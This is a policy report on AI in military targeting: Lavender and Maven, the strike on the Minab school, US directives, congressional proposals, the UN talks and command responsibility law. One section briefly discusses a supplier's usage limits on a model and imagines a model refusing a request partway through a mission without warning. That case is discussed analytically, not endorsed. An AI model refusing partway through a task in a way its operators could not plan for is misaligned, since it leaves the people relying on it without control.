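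Lavender was one of several systems, and The Conversation describes two others that +972 Magazine reported on. Habsora identifies buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? monitors people on Lavender's list and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. Such an alert affects the timing of an attack and also makes the family home its location, which puts more civilians at risk.

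### The Israeli reply

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions. In its public response to the investigation, it denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently check each target against the law and the military's directives.

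The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that a person approved each strike. The officers complain that these people hardly checked before approving, and the military's statement that humans decide does not answer that complaint. Both sides could also be right about the rules, since a directive may have required an independent check that commanders let officers skip in the first weeks, or that officers under pressure skipped anyway.

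The dispute leaves open whether the army had no adequate written procedure for approving Lavender's recommendations or had one that outsiders cannot check. In the first case, an escalation matrix would have supplied missing rules, such as what evidence an officer must see before approving a strike. In the second, a better matrix would have changed little unless someone also enforced it. A log of how long each reviewer spent and which records they opened would help distinguish the two cases, even if only a court or parliamentary committee could read it.

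There is some evidence that speed was a goal. A 2021 book, published under a pen name, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Abraham identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book shows one influential officer's view of human approval before the war, but not the army's orders during it.

### Maven and the first days in Iran

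The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. Software that sets priorities has more influence than software that only gathers data, because it affects what commanders attack first.

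US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Bloomberg reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

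If 1,000 of the 2,000 strikes came in the first 24 hours, the other 1,000 took 72 hours, so the daily rate fell by two-thirds after the first day. That pattern fits a long list prepared before the war better than software discovering targets at a steady rate. With such a list, staff could have checked many of the first day's targets before the fighting started.

Cooper said US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Other US military leaders have given the same assurance. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. By that test, Maven supported the chain. But the test doesn't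 distinguish software that draws a map from software whose recommendations nobody has time to question.

Supporters of the software reasonably argue that people working without it would also miss things. General Votel, the former CENTCOM commander, told Task & Purpose that his forces had often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software that reads all of it might find more targets, and might also find a civilian building that a tired analyst would overlook.

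### Language models that rank targets

Maven also contained a language model. The Decoder reports that it was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The official number of targets hit that day is also roughly 1,000. These figures alone do not establish that commanders accepted nearly every suggestion, because the targets hit may not be the ones Claude suggested.

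These accounts also do not establish how Claude worked on the list. It might have ranked the targets itself, or summarised intelligence reports for people who then ranked them. A language model could rank targets without controlling any weapon. Staff could give it a list of sites with a description of each and ask it to rank them by priority, putting air defences first and considering which aircraft are in range.

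Officers who can reject any target on such a list may still have less control than that power suggests. Suppose a headquarters has 3,000 possible targets and can strike 1,000 of them in a day. If officers review only the top 1,000, they never consider whether one of the other 2,000 was a better choice. The instructions for the ranking therefore matter as much as the review. If targets are ranked only by military value, a site that nobody has checked for ten years can rank as high as one that a drone filmed yesterday. If the ranking also penalises old information, the unchecked site drops down the list until someone looks at it again.

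Language models can make target lists harder to review because they can produce a fluent reason for any target's position on a list. A reviewer may find "naval facility, high value, adjacent to port" convincing, even though it only restates an old database entry. To check it, the reviewer needs to see the entry, its date and a recent image.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found the attack killed at least 156 civilians. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

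The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had once been inside the base, but by 2016 a wall separated them, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone who checked could have seen that it was in civilian use.

A preliminary US military investigation concluded in March that the United States was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

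Later reports give two explanations for why nobody corrected the data. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not share information. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

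The explanations are compatible, since a specific note about the school could have failed to reach the people choosing targets while commanders still received a general warning about old data. But they call for different remedies, because connecting the databases would have delivered the note without helping in cases where commanders already had a warning and decided to go ahead.

The CNN account does not describe automation bias, since these commanders reportedly overrode a warning that the information might be bad. Nor was an enemy forcing them to hurry. The intended target was believed to be a naval base, which could not move, and the United States had chosen when to start the war. If the warnings had covered 100 of the first 1,000 targets, and each recheck had taken two hours, 20 analysts could have finished in ten hours. (The number of targets covered, and the time per check, are invented.)

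### Which human checks did the target pass?

The reports describe at least three points where people could have removed the school from the list. DIA staff could have updated the record when the analyst noticed the changes. CENTCOM officers could have compared the record with a recent image before creating the coordinates. The senior commanders who approved the strikes could have waited for someone to recheck the old intelligence.

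TRT World quotes The New York Times as saying that "many officers" would have been responsible for verifying the target data. Adding officers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose three officers each miss one error in five. If they check independently, all three will miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all consult the same outdated record, they could miss it as often as one officer would, 20% of the time.

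The same record could also have undermined the collateral damage estimate. If the database lists a school as part of a naval base, the school is not counted as a civilian building, so the estimate could come out "low" even if the analyst follows every step correctly.

### Did AI play a part?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. US officials also examined whether AI tools in intelligence systems had contributed. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, said at the time that nobody could rule out that AI had failed to recognise the school.

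Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, not AI, for the deadly strike on a school in Iran (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They gave those interviews less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigators had reported to CENTCOM. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem was how the Defense Department worked, not whether it had included AI in targeting.

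The evidence about outdated data partly supports that argument. An old record, a missed note and a bypassed warning are enough to explain the strike, and all three could have happened without AI. But Maven may still have contributed by passing on the old label, giving the site a high priority, or making it possible to approve so many targets that nobody had time to check this one. To find out, investigators would need the system's logs, which should show who or what first proposed the site, where it ranked, and what the approving officer saw.

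The public has had little chance to check. According to Cohen's sources, investigators submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, but CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the details. The sources said the information could have helped commanders avoid mistakes in the strikes they were still launching. The military had also not ordered the DIA review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years.

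In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. The United States had not replied to the mission's requests for information. Both Rona and Opinio Juris consider the mission's legal reasoning incomplete or unconvincing. In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold its own report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

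CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could work well, because software could compare every target record with recent images, search for a school's website, and show an analyst's old note to the person approving the strike. But it would have to consult sources other than the database it is checking, and commanders could bypass its warnings as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones.

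### Formal authority and practical influence

In both campaigns, people kept the formal authority to approve strikes. Software and databases shaped much of what they were approving.

| Decision | Gaza, according to the officers | Iran, according to officials and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| What to propose as a target | Lavender for people, Habsora for buildings | Maven and military staff, using intelligence databases |
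| When to strike | Alerts from Where's Daddy? when a person returned home | Commanders, with Maven helping to set priorities |
| Whether the information was good enough | The army, by approving Lavender's lists in general | Senior commanders, who bypassed warnings about its age |
| Whether to approve the strike | An officer, sometimes in about 20 seconds | Human commanders |

Software made the pace possible in both cases, but commanders decided how to use it. The Israeli army could have required its officers to read the intelligence behind each name, though this would have meant fewer strikes. US commanders could have begun with the targets whose records were up to date.

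An escalation matrix that required only human approval would have allowed both the 20-second checks in Gaza and the strike on Minab. To prevent either, it would have needed further entries, such as what evidence a reviewer must examine and how old the information may be. It would also have needed a rule to hold fire on a fixed target when the information was outdated, unless a named commander overrode the warning and recorded why.

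## What do current directives, laws and doctrine require?

US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack by an autonomous weapon. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. The directive says weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

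The missing definition gives the armed forces flexibility. An officer who switches a missile battery to automatic mode during a heavy attack may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, even though nobody approves each shot. The same level might be inappropriate for a planned strike on a building in a city. But the directive does not specify how much judgment a commander must exercise in a particular engagement.

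The standard also applies only to the weapon's design. Under a separate rule, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A headquarters could therefore have weapons designed to allow careful judgment while its officers approve targets in seconds.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy four tanks visible on a screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, because it has to pick out the vehicles itself.

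Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator decides which to engage. The directive sets no minimum for how long or how carefully the operator must review a target, so an operator who spent 20 seconds approving one that software had proposed would still count as having selected it.

Homing missiles that guide themselves after launch also count as semi-autonomous, as long as crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected targets. These procedures matter because a seeker can find a friendly aircraft instead, as a Patriot interceptor's did in the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18.

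An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition implies a time limit without specifying one, since the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the weapon reaches its target. A ship's systems might formally meet this definition even if its crew, like the Gettysburg's, did not act in time.

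The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion covers decision-support software such as Maven Smart System. In the strike on the school in Minab, the directive would have applied at most to the Tomahawk missile, and not to the software and databases behind the target list. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

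### Limits on time and area

One of the directive's rules resembles a row in an escalation matrix. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

A time limit on an autonomous search helps keep the commander's judgment from going out of date. Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilian vehicles in a ten-kilometre square, then sends an autonomous drone to search it for missile launchers. If the search lasts 40 minutes, cars travelling at 15 metres per second could enter the square from up to 36 km beyond its edge. If it lasts five minutes, only cars that started within 4.5 km of the edge could enter.

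When the time is up, the drone must stop attacking or request further instructions. If the enemy has jammed its radio link, it cannot make the request, so it must hold fire by default. This also partly addresses the problem of a weapon that loses contact under weapons free shortly before a ceasefire, because the weapon could not keep attacking beyond the period its commander intended.

The protection depends on the commander's instructions, because the directive sets no maximum duration. A commander who intends the weapon to operate for a week could comply with it. The rule also applies only once the weapon has reached its limits, so it does not cover a superior officer's failure to answer a request before then.

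Stopping is not always safe. A ship could be lost if its automatic defences reached their time limit and stopped engaging during a missile attack. The captain would need to set a longer limit or have someone renew it before it ran out.

### Senior review

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, unless it is exempt, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the approvers at both stages. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before the weapon enters service. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon can stay within its limits on time and area, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and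 objects that are not targets.

The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may engage equipment, such as an incoming missile, but not people. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, similar defences for deployed uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

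The exemption for defensive weapons fits Aegis and Patriot's role in missile defense, yet all four closely investigated shootdowns involved one of these systems. Treating them differently is still reasonable because a crew facing a missile has few alternatives to automation. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review, and their displays must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such a display might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, in which an order to prepare the launchers also fired one.

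A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the changes put it outside what the officials approved. The directive lists changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. An update that lets a drone attack ships as well as tanks would probably need a new review. A long series of small updates might never trigger one, even if together they changed which vehicles the software labels hostile. The directive does require further testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, but the senior officials might not see the results.

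These officials decide whether the armed forces may have a type of weapon, but not who may use it on a given day or whose permission that person needs.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of the directive to the defence committees in Congress, with a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The committees can use the expected duration to decide when to ask questions.

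### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

The memorandum does not give the new wording, and its general policies could support either looser or tighter rules. It criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, which suggests faster approvals, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the order could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous warfare.

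The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which authority is exercised. On that wording, a machine cannot be a link in the chain, although it can carry out the orders of someone who is. The memorandum also defines a system as controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action "as needed". A person on the loop could meet that condition, but so could an officer who notices a pattern of errors after a day of strikes and has the software changed, so an updated directive would have to specify how soon the correction must come.

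Some of the new rules may stay secret, because the memorandum also orders a classified annex. Militaries have good reasons to hide parts of an escalation matrix. An enemy who knew that a battery held its fire whenever headquarters failed to answer within three minutes could try to jam the link for three minutes. But a military could keep the exact times secret and still publish which kinds of decisions require a person.

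US doctrine has been changing as well. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the joint targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. This describes a person on the loop, which the 2023 directive does not forbid. How much this matters depends on the action. The person monitoring can easily reverse software's decision to turn a drone's camera towards a suspicious vehicle, but may have only seconds to stop it from firing a missile.

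### What Congress has proposed

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. For fiscal 2027, committees in both chambers proposed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

The Senate committee's version would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment, but the Senate text would also require the Pentagon to make sure that they do. An officer who approved every recommendation without looking could breach the Senate standard even if the weapon met the directive's.

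The Senate text does not put a number on "appropriate" either, but it lists what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor what the system is doing;
- a way to intervene or end its operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The records could be especially useful to investigators after a mistake like the Minab strike. The committee would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are far more common than shootdowns, and an armed force can learn from them before anyone dies. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

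These provisions came largely from a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. These aims can be compatible, since commanders are more likely to use a weapon if they trust its controls. The Pentagon's testing office would have to establish that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

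The Senate committee would also put the existing review process into law. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without a vote. If the review were part of a statute, a future defence secretary would need Congress's agreement to abolish it.

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would leave more of the drafting to the Pentagon. It would give the defence secretary a year to revise the directive and related policies. The new rules would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons. Maven and the language model inside it would both fit that description.

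Under this draft, the Pentagon would sort systems into categories by factors such as mission, autonomy, human role and the consequences of an error. It would then set requirements for each category, including approval, testing, training, override mechanisms and record-keeping. To take two invented examples, a tool that suggests delivery routes could need little more than a periodic check, while one that ranks houses for bombing could need a named approver and a log of the evidence that person opened. The draft leaves the actual requirements to the Pentagon but describes them as "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective", which would give officials plenty of room to argue for light ones.

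Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight". He expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said the software replaces a process in which many people with different expertise check one another, and that it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its plan.

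Another provision in the House draft could make that problem worse. It aims to put new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A headquarters might switch to a new model that ranks targets differently from the old one, and reviewers would need time to learn its typical mistakes. The draft does tell the Pentagon to write procedures for fielding systems rapidly after a material change to their software, models or data. Those procedures would determine whether anyone tests the new rankings before officers rely on them.

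The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It is unconfirmed whether the provisions on human judgment and decision support survived the negotiations. The text is still a bill, so the Pentagon does not yet have to follow it.

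### A new command for autonomous warfare

The 2023 directive makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for writing the joint doctrine that turns policy on these weapons into guidance crews can use. A new command may soon write doctrine too. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the Senate committee's bill would make a similar command responsible for developing doctrine, among other tasks.

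Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. Such a new command needs authority from Congress. The memo proposes that the defence secretary delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly, deliver "persistent combat power" and win the "cost exchange", meaning that the systems should cost the enemy more to fight than they cost the United States to use. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment or delegation. A command that buys and operates thousands of drones would know better than most headquarters how they fail, and could write realistic rules for them. It would also have a reason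 to require few approvals, because each one slows the drones. The chairman or another headquarters could reduce that conflict of interest by approving the command's draft rules.

### May a supplier limit what a commander delegates?

A commander's freedom to delegate may also depend on the company that made the software. Anthropic, whose model Claude formed part of Maven, has been in dispute with the Pentagon over its restrictions on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused to lift them in early 2026.

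NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads these provisions as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

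The government has a strong argument about reliability in battle. If a supplier could switch off targeting software during an attack, it would in effect set the default, but the commander would still be responsible for the result. However, a developer may know more than its customer about where a model fails, so its ban on letting the model fire without approval can be a warning about the product as well as a moral position.

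The limit is much easier to handle if the commander learns of it before a mission. A contract that rules out autonomous firing works much like a rule of engagement, since staff can plan around it or buy different software. A model that unexpectedly refuses a request halfway through a mission leaves the crew with no plan. Even a government that accepted suppliers' limits would need to know all of them before the fighting started.

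### Allies and rivals

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They overlap heavily with the five principles in the US directive. Under both, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither specifies which officer should do so or how quickly.

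The UK's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the US phrase, how much involvement is appropriate depends on the circumstances. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across defence, including decision-support software. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. These officers could make sure that a targeting tool has proper rules, but would not normally approve strikes.

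In 2022, China gave other governments a paper listing five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, very few would qualify, and adding an off switch would be enough to exempt one. Under that reading, a missile battery in automatic mode with a supervising crew would remain acceptable. The paper is a diplomatic position, not an order to Chinese crews, so it is weak evidence of how much authority Chinese commanders delegate.

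Russia contends that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). It has also argued that the UN talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they assigned a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

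Most participating governments argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. JURIST cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates could explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 the experts' task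 was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result non-committal and thinks states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". He has a point in that the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline. But the consensus rule still applies, so the governments that removed "negotiate" in 2026 could prevent the text from becoming binding in 2028.

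The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Even a strong treaty might leave much of an escalation matrix to national forces. For example, it could prohibit weapons that attack people without human approval, but governments would probably not agree on how many seconds a ship's captain should have to decide.

### Deciders, time limits and defaults

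The table compares what the main texts offer for three columns of an escalation matrix when a particular attack is in question.

| Text | Decider | Time limit | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None named; senior officials approve only types of weapon | Whatever the commander and operator intend | End the engagement or get new operator input |
| NSPM-11 | Someone in a chain of command made up of individuals | None | None |
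| Senate committee's provisions | Commanders and operators in general | None | Manual control must be possible, with no stated trigger |
| House draft | For the Pentagon to set by category | For the Pentagon to set | For the Pentagon to set |
| NATO principles | None | None | Deactivation must be possible, with no stated trigger |
| UN mandate | None | None | None |

Much of this is to be expected, because a directive or treaty that covers every weapon cannot name the officer on duty, and a fixed number of seconds that suited a bomber would be useless for a ship. Those details belong in rules of engagement and in orders for a particular operation, many of which are secret. The general texts could still require such orders to contain all three entries without dictating their content.

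The directive's rule on time and area is the only one in the table with a usable default. To apply it, a commander would have to turn an intention into numbers that software can follow, such as 40 minutes and a ten-kilometre square. The rule also sets no deadline for answering requests. If an operator asked a general in the tenth minute for permission to strike a doubtful target, the general could reply in the thirty-ninth without breaking any rule in the table.

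## Who answers for a strike the machine recommended or started?

When rules do not specify before an attack who makes the decision, it is harder to determine afterwards who was responsible. An operator, a commander, a headquarters and a software company may all have contributed to a strike that killed civilians by mistake. International criminal law can punish individuals, but it usually requires intent or knowledge, and people who trusted a faulty machine may have had neither. The state they served may still be responsible.

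### Command responsibility

A commander who orders a war crime is directly responsible for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* distinguishes this from command responsibility, under which commanders answer for failing to stop or punish their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine grew out of trials after the Second World War, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions put it in writing in 1977.

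Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to teach their forces the law, prevent breaches, and punish or report those who commit them, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *duty of commanders*. Under Article 86, superiors remain responsible for a subordinate's breach if they "knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it (ICRC, *Article 86*, 1977). Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC considers command responsibility part of customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

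The doctrine requires commanders only to take steps within their power, so they are not liable for everything that goes wrong. But tribunal rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network establish that a commander who could have prevented a crime cannot make up for failing to do so by punishing the culprits later.

Laws differ on what a commander must have known. Suppose a targeting program has made several mistakes, and a commander has received the reports but not read them. The Protocol's wording probably covers this commander, who had the information. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), uses the words "should have known", which could also cover a commander who never asked for error reports. Australia's Criminal Code, quoted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, requires the commander to have known or been reckless. CJAD's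 *Individual criminal responsibility* defines a reckless person as someone who is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification. A commander who never opened the reports might not have been aware of any risk.

### A commander approves a bad recommendation

Suppose software labels a family home as an enemy command post, an officer approves the strike, and the family dies. The officer gave the order, so a prosecutor would first consider direct responsibility. But Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that accidents involving military AI do not meet the definitions of war crimes when the people involved lacked intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly believed the label probably committed no war crime, even if they checked it for only 20 seconds.

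The law is less clear when the officer knew the software was unreliable. The ICC's appeals judges have interpreted its usual standard as requiring virtual certainty about what will happen, while the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol accepts recklessness for some crimes. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) describes both readings. If the software is wrong about one target in ten, any given strike has a 10% chance of being a mistake, which is far from certain. But if an officer approves 100 such targets unchecked, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 99.997% (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰). A court would have to decide whether to consider the single strike or the whole list. That choice matters less under a recklessness standard, because 10% is already a substantial risk. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike would also be more exposed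 to liability under that standard.

A decision to strike can be questionable even when the software is right. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom an experimental AI tool had located from intercepted calls. Commanders approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy say the reliance on AI complicates accountability, but on these facts the tool found the right man and the commanders decided how much harm to accept. As with any other strike, a prosecutor would have to ask whether they knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

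An operator who only passed on the bad recommendation would rarely face more than discipline, unless they hid an error they knew about. Senior officers who told their staff to approve target lists without checking them are at greater legal risk, especially if they knew the lists included civilians. But they are liable under command responsibility only if the approving officers committed crimes.

Developers are the hardest to prosecute. Spadaro notes that a prosecutor would have to prove the developer's own intent, a causal link to the attack, and that the law of war applied to the work, which may have been done years before the conflict. Suing the company is also difficult in the United States. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes a Supreme Court rule that protects contractors from liability for defects in some designs the government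 chose. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors, including suppliers of the Aegis system, in *Nejad v. United States*. US courts dismissed the litigation over the shootdown. In a related case, an appeals court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military targets with authorised force.

### The system errs inside its limits

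Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to spend 40 minutes searching a ten-kilometre square for missile launchers. The drone stays within those limits but destroys a lorry carrying pipes and kills its driver. The drone had passed its tests, and nobody had reported this kind of mistake before.

Spadaro argues that a first malfunction like this might not be a war crime, because the operator lacked the necessary intent. The operator's superior would then not be liable either, since command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. But both are now on notice. If the operator knowingly uses the faulty drone again and the superior does nothing, both could be liable for what follows. The superior may have to ground the drone until someone fixes it.

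An error puts other commanders on notice only if they hear about it. If three units each destroy a lorry by mistake and nobody compares reports, each commander may think theirs was the first error. The headquarters that authorised the drone is best placed to see the pattern, so its officers should be responsible for collecting reports and warning every unit. If the developer knew about the fault and concealed it, the government might have a claim under the contract, but a war crimes charge would still require proof of the developer's intent or knowledge.

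*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) uses the doctrine to define commanders' duties when they deploy such weapons. They should tell their forces about the weapon's limitations, restrict the time and area in which it operates, and investigate any unexpected action. A commander who had done all this would have a good defence in the case of the lorry, but one who had sent the same drone over a busy town for a week would not.

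Scharf and Bazzy would go further and have courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander could then be criminally liable for a machine's unlawful attack because they should have known about the danger, without proof that any human subordinate had committed a crime. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too. Nobody can discipline software, so the duty to discipline would shift to the people responsible for it.

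Spadaro rejects the comparison. Courts decide whether someone is a superior partly by looking at powers such as promoting, disciplining and replacing people, and a commander cannot threaten a drone with punishment. A machine also cannot have the intent that makes an attack a crime. Spadaro also thinks it unfair to convict commanders for machine behaviour they could not predict. Spadaro's is the better reading of current law, and even Scharf and Bazzy present their idea as an adaptation for judges to make. Their extension to developers is especially weak, because a programmer usually has no power to stop an attack or punish the soldiers who carry it out.

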